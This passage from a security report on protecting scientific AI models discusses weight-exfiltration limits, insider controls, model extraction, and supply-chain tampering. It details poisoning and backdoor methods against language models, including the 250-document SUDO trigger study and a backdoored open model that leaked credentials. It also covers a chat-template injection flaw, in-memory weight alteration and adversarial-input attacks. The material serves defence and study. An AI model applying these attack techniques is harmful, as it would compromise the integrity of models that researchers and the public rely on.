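| 1 GB a day | 14 days | 3.5 days |
| 1 MB a day | 38 years | Nearly 10 years |

The rate limit on outgoing data has to cover every route out, including backups and administrators' connections, and somebody has to investigate when traffic approaches the limit. Guo and Tomlinson mention rate-limited gateways only as an option for some high-security AI data centres.

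Limiting outgoing data is hard on research networks because they are built to move large datasets quickly. At 1 GB a day, a 10-terabyte dataset would take about 27 years to reach a collaborator. Even an ordinary firewall can severely slow a large transfer if it drops a few packets, because the usual method of sending data over the internet slows down whenever a packet is lost and takes a while to speed up again on a long route. Many centres therefore put their transfer nodes in a "Science DMZ", a separate part of the network where simple rules about which addresses may connect replace the full firewall. Encryption adds to the difficulty because network monitoring can't reveal whether 3.5 GB of encrypted traffic contains model weights or microscope images.

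The builders can restrict transfers of the weights without slowing other data by keeping the weights off the Science DMZ, the fast network path for large scientific datasets. The controlled version of the weights would sit on separate storage that the transfer nodes cannot reach, behind its own 1 MB gateway. When the builders need to move the weights, two named people would approve the transfer and its destination.

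### People with permission to touch the file

An egress limit does little against an employee who can walk out with a disk, or an administrator who can change the limit. The first step against insiders is to reduce the number of people who can access the weights. Most researchers need only the model's answers, and an administrator who repairs disks doesn't need the key that decrypts the files on them. NIST's draft overlay adds that administrators should use separate, ordinary accounts for their own research, so that a mistake or malicious program in that work doesn't run with full privileges.

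The second step is to require two people for the most dangerous actions, such as copying the weights or releasing their key. Suppose ten administrators can do this, and each has a 1% chance in a given year of being dishonest or having their credentials stolen. The chance that at least one is compromised is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The chance that two or more are is about 0.4%:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.4%

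A two-person rule therefore cuts the yearly risk by a factor of about 22. This calculation assumes that the ten cases are independent. The benefit would be much smaller if several administrators could fall for the same fraudulent email on the same morning. The two approvers should therefore use separate devices and preferably work for different managers. The rule also fails if the second person approves every request without checking it.

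Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders too, because they act on their own with legitimate access. The example agent can submit computing jobs, and each job normally runs with the permissions of the account that submitted it. The agent's account should therefore have no permission to read the weights, even when the researcher using it does.

### RAND's controls for SL3

The controlled version needs SL3, the level meant to withstand organised criminals and insiders. Until August 2026, a project that chose this level had to work out most of the controls for itself. RAND's 2024 report gave general advice, such as gathering all copies of the weights onto a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, hardening the programs that use the weights, starting an insider-threat programme and paying outsiders to attack the system.

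RAND's new framework turns the level into 262 security controls adapted from SP 800-53, the federal catalogue. They address 31 attack vectors, or ways to reach the weights, that RAND considers highly feasible. Because the controls come from that catalogue, a national laboratory can give them to the staff and assessors who already handle its other systems. The laboratory probably has some of the controls in place, but probably not all, because the federal baselines are based on the harm a breach would cause and RAND's controls are based on what an attacker can do.

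RAND designed the controls so that an organisation can add them in stages over six to 12 months, or between five and ten new controls a week. A first-phase Genesis award lasts nine months, so a team that started on the first day might finish only when the award ends. The work may also take longer on a shared supercomputer, because a project can restrict its own folder but can't redesign login nodes and file systems that hundreds of other projects use. Before they commit to SL3, the builders should sort the controls into those the laboratory already has, those the project can add and those the laboratory would have to change for everyone. If the last group is large, a separate server for the controlled version will probably be quicker.

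In a related RAND report on AI research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add four main measures at the third level: formal classification with strict separation of information, insider-risk controls, divided networks and checks on suppliers. The report suggests that most of the effort will go into these. Few university groups have any of them, but a national laboratory has most of them for its sensitive work.

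The framework is not meant to stop intelligence agencies, and its list of 31 attack vectors excludes attacks that RAND considers less feasible. Like the security levels, it covers only theft and leaves misuse and altered inputs to other measures. The controls protect the partner's virus measurements only if the builders extend them to that dataset.

### What SL5 would cost a research project

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) also proposes facilities that would only run trained models and could protect them from the most capable states.

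Partitioning divides the system into compartments, so that an attacker who takes over one doesn't automatically reach the others. Data diodes carry data in only one direction. In a typical optical diode, one end has a transmitter but no receiver, so no change to the software can send data back. A service that answers questions still needs a way to send answers out, but its designers can limit this to a single, simple link that does nothing else. Formal methods are mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. RAND would use them for the most critical parts, including the protocols that compartments use to communicate.

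Proofs of this kind are practical only for small systems, so the design has as few features as possible. RAND acknowledges the resulting drawbacks (limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access) and recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Each of those restrictions would hurt ordinary research. Scientists regularly change and recompile their programs, and NIST mentions one data-mining package that depends on 150 other software packages. Nobody could prove all of that software correct and then keep it unchanged for years. The facility also runs only finished models, so the team could not train its protein model further there when new measurements arrived.

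Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) argue in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that building frontier AI requires security standards that interfere as little as possible with productivity and can change over time. That goal is harder to reach than RAND's, because every update gives an attacker another chance to insert a fault. In *Applying STPA*, Comer and Young (2026) describe a method for planning an AI data centre that could resist attack by a state. STPA starts from the losses to prevent and works back to the decisions and controls that could allow them. They found that only specialists in each subject could make the plans accurate, and that the process needed an experienced facilitator.

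RAND says proven technology is enough to build its proposed facilities today, but it recommends detailed design and prototypes first, so a research project cannot expect to rent space in one soon. The protein project can still use the design's cheapest idea, a separate compartment with one narrow exit.

### Copying the model through its answers

A thief can also copy a model's abilities without accessing its weights. In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. No large file leaves the system, and every query may look legitimate.

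In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models on a large scale. Anthropic, which has a stake in the matter as the alleged victim, counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account.

Extraction can also recover actual weights. In 2024, researchers reconstructed the entire final layer of two of OpenAI's older language models for under $20, using detailed probability data that the service returned with its answers. They did not obtain the rest of either model.

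The protein model's controlled version is a better target for extraction than its public version, which nobody needs to extract because it is cheap to rebuild. An attacker who already had the public weights could query the controlled version for the predicted effects of 500,000 changes to virus proteins, as many as the partner measured. At a tenth of a cent per query, the answers would cost $500, and training on them would cost less than $100. The copy would also learn the model's errors, so it would probably be worse than the original, but it might be good enough to be dangerous.

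A limit of 20 requests a day changes the sum:

500,000 ÷ 20 = 25,000 account-days

An attacker would need 68 years to complete the extraction with one account, 500 days with 50 accounts, and just over a day with 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Requiring a real identity and an approved project for access therefore protects against extraction as well as misuse.

The builders can also return less information. A protein model can report the probability of each of the 20 amino acids at every position, or 6,000 numbers for a protein of 300 letters. An imitator can learn far more from those numbers than from the 300 letters alone. At four bytes each, they would also raise the controlled version's outgoing data from 0.3 MB to 24 MB a day, and with a limit that high, a thief could send out a compressed copy of the weights in about five months. Researchers often have good uses for the probabilities, so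 the gateway could provide them only to projects that explain why they need them.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging queries and answers to detect extraction. The logs are harder to interpret in biology than in most fields because researchers commonly examine every possible single amino acid change to a protein. For a protein of 300 amino acids, that means 300 × 19 = 5,700 systematic queries, which might look just like an extraction attack. Researchers should therefore register large scans in advance and name the protein, so that the gateway can raise the query limit for that protein only.

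## Checking data, software and downloaded models for tampering

Limiting outgoing data doesn't protect against files that were already faulty when they arrived. The protein model's builders rely on public sequence databases and free code libraries. Suppose they also download an open language model to run the agent. An attacker who alters one of these doesn't have to break into the laboratory, because the builders bring the altered file in themselves.

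| Link in the chain | In the example | What an alteration could do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Protein sequences from open databases | Teach the model a false pattern |
| Labels | The partner's measurement attached to each sequence | Make the model misjudge one family of proteins |
| Code libraries | Free software that trains and runs the models | Steal credentials or change answers |
| Containers | Packages that hold a program and all its libraries | Replace every library at once |
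| Downloaded weights | The agent's language model | Bring in a hidden fault |
| Weights in memory | The copy on an accelerator during a job | Change answers while the file on disk stays correct |

In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package to Python's main public software collection under the name of a component that test versions of the AI toolkit PyTorch needed. For about five days, Linux computers that installed the test version also fetched the malicious package, which sent out files, including SSH keys. In 2020, attackers had used stolen SSH keys to move between European supercomputer centres.

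Accidental software faults can also change a model's answers. *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026) describes how University of Maryland researchers sent many overlapping requests to vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. They found 16 vulnerabilities, ten of which the programs' developers confirmed. Some showed one user's private prompt to another, and others silently corrupted answers to unrelated questions. Users tend to blame the model for these errors, so they may not look for a fault in the software.

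### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning works because training fits a model to whatever examples it receives, including planted ones. Poisoning can make a model worse in general, but an attacker usually gains more from a narrow fault that nobody notices.

A backdoor is the narrowest kind. The attacker picks a trigger that hardly ever occurs naturally and plants examples in which the wrong output follows it. The model learns the link because no honest example contradicts it, and it behaves normally on everything else. (A manipulated input, by contrast, exploits weaknesses that an untampered model already has.)

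Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor. Suppose the trigger in the protein model is one particular string of six amino acids. There are 20⁶, or 64 million, such strings, and a protein of 300 letters contains 295 of them. If the letters were random, the chance that the 500 proteins in the builders' stability test would include the trigger is about:

500 × 295 ÷ 64,000,000 ≈ 0.23%

An attacker can also add a backdoor after training and then redistribute the model. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to do this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. When the altered model ran inside a coding tool and encountered its trigger, it exposed the project's credentials. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu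 Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would mean hundreds of millions of words. The study was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

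The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in the input. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller models and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

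| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The researchers gave each model 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, which measures how unpredictable the text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model was not protected by having seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

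Smaller experiments gave similar results. Whether a trigger made a model switch from English to German also depended on the number of poisoned examples, although further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. When the researchers fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This matters for the controlled version of the protein model, because its builders fine-tune it on a single partner's measurements.

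### Subtler faults

Gibberish suited the experiment because the researchers could measure it during training. It is also simple to teach and obvious to anyone who sees it. An attacker who wanted the protein model to overrate one family of enzymes would have to shift its estimates by a believable amount, despite many untampered examples in the training data. That might take far more than 250 documents. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant faulty code or bypass safeguards than to cause gibberish.

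Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Many protein models get no such training, so their builders can't count on it to remove a backdoor.

A test with medical text suggests that poisoned training data can cause subtle faults. In January 2025, researchers at New York University reported in *Nature Medicine* that they had replaced 0.001% of a language model's training text with medical misinformation. The poisoned models made more harmful medical statements than clean ones but did equally well on common medical benchmarks. Misinformation is closer to the protein model's problem than gibberish is, but a test on language doesn't show how many false sequences would mislead a protein model.

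There is also disagreement about how much the low number helps an attacker. Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty was always getting their material into the training data, and that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the data after the attacker can no longer change it. But access may be easy. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Public sequence databases also accept submissions from many laboratories. Inspection works best when the defender knows what to look for, such as gibberish, and plausible but false protein measurements have no such obvious sign.

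### Records, checksums and signatures

The checks begin with provenance records, which show where each dataset came from, who changed it and how. According to ExecutiveGov, 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners recommends verifying provenance when collecting data and then checking quality. If a contributor later turns out to be dishonest, the records let the builders find everything that person supplied and every model trained on it.

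A provenance record can't show that a measurement was true when somebody entered it. The builders can compare a random sample with the partner's original laboratory notebooks. Suppose someone has altered 250 of the partner's 500,000 measurements, or 0.05%. The chance that a sample of 1,000 includes at least one altered record is:

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

To have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned record, the builders would have to check about 6,000 records. This is tedious but possible for the partner's dataset, and impractical for public data, where the poisoned share could be thousands of times smaller.

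Software needs a similar record, a bill of materials that lists every component. When someone discovers a fault in a library, developers can then see at once which of their systems contain it. The G7 countries have issued guidance on such lists for AI that also covers models and datasets, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

For most downloaded models, the record starts with the finished weights, because the publisher doesn't release the training data. A project that needs the record to go back further can choose a model with public training data. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia are supporting the research institute Ai2 in building such models for science (Wells, *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models*). Users of these models can trace an answer to similar examples in the training data.

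A checksum shows whether a file has changed since someone recorded its correct state. A program calculates this short string of characters from the whole file, and the string changes if even one bit of the file does. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make an altered file with the same checksum. Checking the 14 GB weights file takes less than a minute on a disk that reads 500 megabytes a second. But an attacker who controls a download page can replace both the file and its checksum, so the builders should get the two from different places.

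Checksums need to cover more than a model's weights. *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (Network Security Magazine, 2026) describes a flaw, found by Oasis Security, that let a malicious web page rewrite a local model's chat template, the text that software wraps around every message. An attacker could have inserted hidden instructions there without changing the weights. A container name such as "latest" can also point to a different container later, so jobs should request a container by its checksum.

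To add a digital signature, the publisher signs the file's checksum with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key approved this exact file, but not that the file is safe. In 2020, customers of SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, installed a validly signed update that contained a backdoor, because attackers had altered the program before the company signed it.

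Microsoft and Nvidia recommend verifying a model's origin before testing its behaviour. They explain in joint guidance, quoted by Help Net Security, that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." They advise organisations to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

In the example, the builders could require that no production job starts unless its data, code, container, weights and settings match a signed list. An assessor can test this by changing one byte in each and trying to start the job.

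### Safe formats and scanners

Some model files can run malicious code as soon as someone opens them. Many older ones use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Loading the file runs those instructions, and an attacker can add ones that launch any program. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the model's numbers and a short description of how to arrange them. The builders should accept only formats like this and refuse models that come with extra code, unless somebody has reviewed that code. Weights stored in a safe format can still contain a backdoor, because a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers.

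File scanners look for signs of malicious code. They are useful when a project can't avoid pickle, but attackers can design files to get past them. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Their pickle files had been deliberately damaged, and the site's scanner had missed them.

Other scanners search a model's weights for backdoors, usually by looking for a small change to the input that reliably causes a wrong answer. They catch many simple backdoors, but Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes one they miss. Researchers at the universities of Tennessee and Florida split the backdoor between an image-recognition model and the chip that runs the model. They changed the weights of up to three neurons, the model's small calculating units, so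 that a trigger in the input produced unusually high values. Circuits hidden in the chip then detected those values and forced the wrong answer.

On the altered chip, the simplest version misclassified every image containing the trigger. It misclassified fewer than 1% on a normal chip, so two established scanners found nothing in the model. Fine-tuning the model and pruning it (removing parts that seem unnecessary) also failed to stop the attack. An attacker would have to tamper with both the chip and the model, which is much harder at a national laboratory than in the supply chain for phones and cars. But the experiment shows why a model that passes its tests on one machine may still fail on another.

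### Reference results and a first run in isolation

The builders can keep a private set of proteins whose stability they have measured in the laboratory, run the model on them and compare the answers. The set has to stay private because an attacker who knew it could make sure the altered model got those proteins right. The test should run on the machines that will serve researchers, after every change to the model or software. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers differently, so the builders need to decide in advance how large a difference counts as a failure.

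Some of the faults described in Brachfeld's article appear only when several requests overlap, so a test on an idle system would miss them. The gateway can therefore mix a few reference proteins into normal traffic throughout the day, which may also reveal an alteration that happens after the model starts. However, the comparison covers only the proteins in the reference set, so if an attacker has targeted a family that the set leaves out, the results will look correct.

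The builders should first run any downloaded model on an isolated machine with no network connection, no real credentials and only copies of data. They can leave false credentials there and watch whether anything tries to read or send them. Isolation limits the damage from code that acts immediately, and the machine is a good place to run the scanners and the reference test. But a backdoor remains inactive until its trigger appears, so even after a clean first week, the agent and its tools each need limited permissions.

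### Altering weights in memory

Even when all these checks succeed, a model can give altered answers if somebody changes its weights after the computer has loaded them. On 29 October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of this, carried out in partnership with Nvidia, according to Garland (2026) in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*.

According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Eclypsium's researchers greatly increased the probability that a model gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another case, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The researchers said that the attack takes less than a minute and that the user notices nothing.

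The attacker generally needs network access to either a data processing unit (a chip that helps run data centres) or a baseboard management controller (a small computer for managing a server remotely). Certain security settings must also be off. The attacker can then read and change the server's memory without going through its operating system.

Nvidia replied that it had reviewed "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry. It also said that strong memory-access protections can block the attack. Two hardware security experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks.

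Eclypsium sells protection for this kind of hardware and Nvidia sells the hardware, so each has a commercial reason for its emphasis. They agree that the defences work only if somebody has configured them properly, but it isn't safe to assume that this has been done. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) discusses a different attack that also requires the computer's memory-access protection to be off, and notes that this is the default setting. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own security team found 18 vulnerabilities in management controller software and wrote nine working attacks.

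An attacker may not need to change many weights. In the GPUHammer attack, researchers repeatedly accessed parts of an Nvidia processor's memory until bits in neighbouring parts flipped from 0 to 1 or back. This reduced the accuracy of AI models from 80% to less than 1%, according to Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability*. The reason lies in how computers store numbers. In the common 16-bit format called half precision, some bits set the size of the number, and flipping the most important of them can turn a weight of 0.01 into:

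0.01 × 2¹⁶ ≈ 655

Such a drastic change would soon show up in the reference test. Eclypsium's targeted changes are more worrying for research because most answers would stay normal.

The builders should ask the laboratory for evidence that memory-access protection is on for every server that runs the model, and that only the separate management network can reach the controllers. Error-correcting memory should also be on, because it repairs most single flipped bits. Confidential computing keeps outside devices away from protected memory. It also checks hardware and software through a process called attestation, but according to NVIDIA this typically happens once, at startup, so it would not by itself reveal a later change. Reloading the weights from a verified file before each job removes any earlier changes to them, but an intruder who still has access can change them again.

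### Two NSF projects on tampering in science

Few research groups have someone who can check data, software and downloaded models for tampering. NSF is funding a trial of a shared service called VERITAS with a three-year grant of $896,000. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *NSF backs new effort to secure scientific AI* (2026) describes a plan to introduce standard records for projects that receive large amounts of computing time. A model card will list a model's origin, changes, intended use and known limits, and a datasheet will do the same for a dataset.

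VERITAS will also create the post of AI assurance engineer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The engineer will scan model files, look for software vulnerabilities and assess the risks of agents before selected projects go into use. Students will practise finding poisoned data and suspect models. The grant provides about $299,000 a year for all of this, so the engineer will probably review only a small part of the centre's AI work. The project could still be valuable if it records how long each review takes and how many real faults it finds.

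Indiana University has a separate NSF grant of $1.18 million to study the open models that scientists use most, according to iXBT's *Университет Индианы займётся поиском уязвимостей в открытых ИИ-моделях*, a Russian-language report. Sagar Samtani's team will identify those models and map their vulnerabilities, then build tools that help scientists judge the risks, choose safer alternatives and generate fixes. The team will test the tools with Jetstream2, a national research cloud that serves hundreds of federally funded projects.

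Both projects are plans, and neither seems to have published results. In the meantime, the national laboratory in the example can check each outside model once and offer the approved copy through the gateway. That is more reliable than expecting 2,000 researchers to check their own downloads, but one missed backdoor would reach all of them. The laboratory therefore needs to record which projects used each version, so it can withdraw a bad model and tell those teams which results to recheck.

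## Making scientific models withstand manipulated inputs

An attacker can make a model give a badly wrong answer by altering its input. Checksums and reference results don't reveal this weakness, because the attacker doesn't change the model. Someone who wanted the protein model to overrate an enzyme could submit a slightly different sequence, and neither the sequence nor the answer would need to look unusual.

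### The attacker's problem in mathematical form

Suppose a model *f* turns an input *x* into a prediction, and a loss function *L* measures how far that prediction is from the right answer *y*. The attacker looks for a change δ, within a set *S* of allowed changes, that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in S

The set *S* contains the changes an attacker can make without anyone noticing. For a photograph, researchers usually let every pixel change by up to ε, an amount too small for a person to see.

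The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest way to find such a change. Training uses the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight. The attacker instead holds the weights fixed and calculates the gradient for each number in the input. Then the attacker moves every number by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

For small changes, this raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Suppose the protein model represents each amino acid internally by 1,000 numbers, so that a protein of 300 letters becomes 300,000 numbers, and that each has a gradient of 0.001 in one direction or the other. With ε = 0.01, the loss rises by:

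300,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 3

The loss is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer, in which case a rise of 3 divides that probability by about 20. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the loss by only about 0.005. A model can therefore seem stable under random noise and still fail against an attacker. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and bring the result back inside *S* after each one.

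### What counts as a small change

The calculation above alters the model's internal numbers, and the result usually matches no real protein because amino acids can't be changed by fractions. An attacker who can submit only letters has to swap whole amino acids, but can still use the gradient to choose which ones. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the numbers representing the new and old amino acids gives an estimate of how much each swap would raise the loss. A single gradient calculation is enough to rank all 5,700 possible single swaps in a 300-letter protein, and the attacker then tries the most promising.

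Testers should rank the swaps too. The project's draft requirement on altered inputs allows 1,000 attempts on each protein, and testers who choose them at random will find fewer failures than a real attacker would. For single swaps, they can simply try everything. At a tenth of a cent per query, the costs for one protein of 300 letters are:

| Letters changed | Possible variants | Cost of trying them all |
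|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,700 | About $6 |
| 2 | 16 million | About $16,000 |
| 3 | 30 billion | About $30 million |

Swapping a single amino acid can also change how the real protein behaves (one such swap in haemoglobin causes sickle-cell disease), so *y* has to be the right answer for the altered input.

A weather model takes in temperature, wind, pressure and other variables for the whole globe. A change that is tiny at every point may still be physically impossible, for example if the air warms without a matching change in pressure. For sensor readings, the most important factor is which sensors the attacker controls. Someone who has hacked one thermometer can change its reading a lot but can't change the others, so the set of allowed changes should limit how many readings change as well as how far each one moves.

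### SafeGenes and attacks inside the model

Zhan and Moore (2025), in *SafeGenes*, attacked models that predict whether a mutation causes disease. They fine-tuned several protein language models from the ESM family, including ESM1b, ESM1v and smaller versions of ESM2, to separate harmful from harmless mutations in inherited cardiomyopathies (diseases of the heart muscle) and arrhythmias (disorders of heart rhythm).

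For a sequence *s*, the model estimates the probability of the amino acid at each position. Adding the logarithms gives a plausibility score:

PLL(s) = Σ log P(sᵢ | s)

The prediction depends on the gap between the normal and mutated sequences, |PLL(normal) − PLL(mutated)|. A large gap suggests a harmful mutation.

Zhan and Moore tried two kinds of attack. The first applied the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), with ε = 0.01, to the embeddings, the numbers that represent each amino acid inside the model. The second, a "soft prompt" attack, put ten artificial tokens in front of both sequences and adjusted the tokens' numbers until the predictions got worse. One version pushed predictions for both harmful and harmless mutations in the wrong direction, while a targeted version only made harmless mutations look harmful.

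| Attack | Disease group | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Cardiomyopathy | AUC | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| FGSM | Arrhythmia | AUC | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Targeted soft prompt | Cardiomyopathy | AUPR | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Targeted soft prompt | Arrhythmia | AUPR | 0.83 | 0.79 |

AUC is the chance that the model scores a random harmful mutation above a random harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5. AUPR falls when the model raises more false alarms for the same number of correct detections. The targeted attack did the most damage across all the models, lowering AUC by up to 10 percentage points in the smaller ESM2 models. The larger models did somewhat better but still lost accuracy.

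The direction of these results is consistent, but their size is uncertain. In another experiment on the full cardiomyopathy data, Zhan and Moore report that FGSM lowered AUC from 0.78 to 0.73, a much smaller drop than the one in the table, and they don't explain the difference. They also describe the soft prompt attack inconsistently, as updating the whole model in one passage and only the prompt in another. This matters because an attacker who can retrain the model doesn't need to manipulate its inputs.

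Both attacks also need unusual access. An attacker can alter raw inputs just by supplying data, perhaps by submitting a sequence or tampering with a sensor. But altering internal representations requires access to the running program, or to a service that accepts embeddings in place of letters. Anyone who can rewrite numbers inside the program could probably change the answer directly. The protein model's builders can block most of this access by making the gateway accept only the 20 amino-acid letters.

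Attacks on embeddings are still useful as a test. Every letter swap also changes the embeddings, so a model that withstands all embedding changes up to a certain size will withstand any swap that causes a smaller change. A model that fails the test may still withstand every letter swap, because the altered embeddings may not correspond to any real protein. *GenoArmory* (2025) extends this kind of testing to DNA models and provides a common procedure for comparing attacks and defences, along with a set of adversarial samples that developers can train on.

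### False storms and hidden heat waves

Weather models use measurements as input, and an attacker can alter these slightly. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, Google's AI forecasting model. Their hypothetical attacker controlled one of about a hundred weather satellites and could raise the normal noise in the data by at most 0.25%.

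The researchers picked 100 large towns and cities at random, chose a date in 2022 for each, and altered the data from two days before. On average, raising the noise by about 0.08% was enough to produce a forecast of extreme wind or temperature, and less than 0.05% was enough for extreme rain. At the full 0.25%, the attack added 30.7 metres per second to the forecast wind, 24.6 °C to the temperature or 221 mm to the rainfall over 12 hours. The researchers also hid real events, removing the rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the forecast for the region it hit and moving the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina (2005) away from New Orleans.

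Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that the attack has practical limits. It relies on the model's weights, though the developers of many leading weather models publish them. An attacker without the weights might need 1,000 or more trial forecasts, which would take about 500 days at one every 12 hours. The researchers also altered the global grid that weather services build by merging observations, whereas a satellite operator can alter only the observations that go into it. Because forecasters continually update their predictions, the attacker would also have to keep the deception going.

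Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) define the allowed set more explicitly in *Forecasting Fails*. The team, which included researchers from Lawrence Livermore, attacked another AI weather model, FourCastNet. They restricted which variables could change, in which region, how extreme the values could become and how abruptly they could vary from place to place. They pushed a 24-hour forecast towards the conditions expected after 120 hours by altering only the temperature near the ground. When they confined the changes to part of South America, the forecast there shifted but didn't match their target.

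Arif and colleagues emphasise that the temperature attack was only 57% as large as random noise that had hardly affected FourCastNet's forecasts. But the noise was spread over all 20 of the model's variables, and the attack changed one. Each altered number therefore moved further than it would have with the noise:

0.565 × √20 ≈ 2.5 times as far

The attack was therefore less subtle than the comparison suggests. The GenCast study is stronger evidence because it covers many places and dates and sets a separate limit for each variable.

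Neither team ran a conventional weather simulation from the altered data. The atmosphere is sensitive to small differences, so some of the shift could reflect real physics. This sensitivity is unlikely to explain a change of 24.6 °C in two days, but a simulation would show how much of the shift is the AI model's error.

### A power grid where the right answer is known

*Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (Parker, 2026) avoided this problem by recalculating the right answer for each altered input. Parker studied a neural network that predicts voltages and power flows in an electricity grid. Engineers can get the same results by solving a set of physical equations, but the network is faster.

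Parker searched for the smallest input changes that would make the network predict an acceptable voltage, at least 0.94 of the normal value, when the equations gave 0.90 or less. The test grid had 14 buses, or connection points. The search succeeded in 65 of 90 attempts, usually by changing only two inputs. In one case, changing the voltage setting at a single bus by 0.04 was enough.

All the altered inputs stayed within the grid's normal operating limits, so a check for out-of-range values would have accepted them. The results show that an operator could see a safe voltage on the screen while the actual voltage was too low. They don't show how often a utility's own model would fail, because the grid is very small and Parker trained the network himself.

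### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it, and the model learns from the altered examples. The aim is to find weights *w* that keep the average loss low even when the attacker makes the worst allowed change to each example:

minimise over w: the average of [maximum over δ in S of L(f_w(x + δ), y)]

A typical version of adversarial training takes ten attack steps for every training step, and each attack step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step. This multiplies the total computing by 11. For the public version of the protein model, the cost would rise from $58,000 to about $640,000. Fine-tuning the controlled version would still cost only about $1,000.

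Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. Researchers at MIT tested it in 2018 on a standard set of small photographs. It raised accuracy under a strong attack from about 4% to 46% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95% to 87%. A similar loss in the protein model would violate the draft requirement, which allows accuracy to fall by no more than 2 percentage points.

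The method also protects only against changes like those in *S*. If the builders define *S* carelessly, they could train the model to ignore mutations that matter. The swaps used in training therefore need the same experimental evidence as those in the draft requirement's test, and few proteins have enough measurements for that. For weather models, Imgrund and colleagues think adversarial training would probably require too much computation or make forecasts worse, but they didn't test it.

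### A guarantee from adding noise

Randomised smoothing provides a mathematical guarantee, which the other defences usually lack. The operator makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Let *p* be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy produces the top answer, and assume the worst case, in which all the remaining probability goes to a single rival. No change smaller than *R* can then alter the result:

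R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area below it. The formula follows because an attacker who shifts the input by a distance *d* also shifts every noisy copy by *d*, or d/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the top answer's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). Another answer can tie with it when that share reaches one half, which happens at d = σΦ⁻¹(p).

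With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9:

R = 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64

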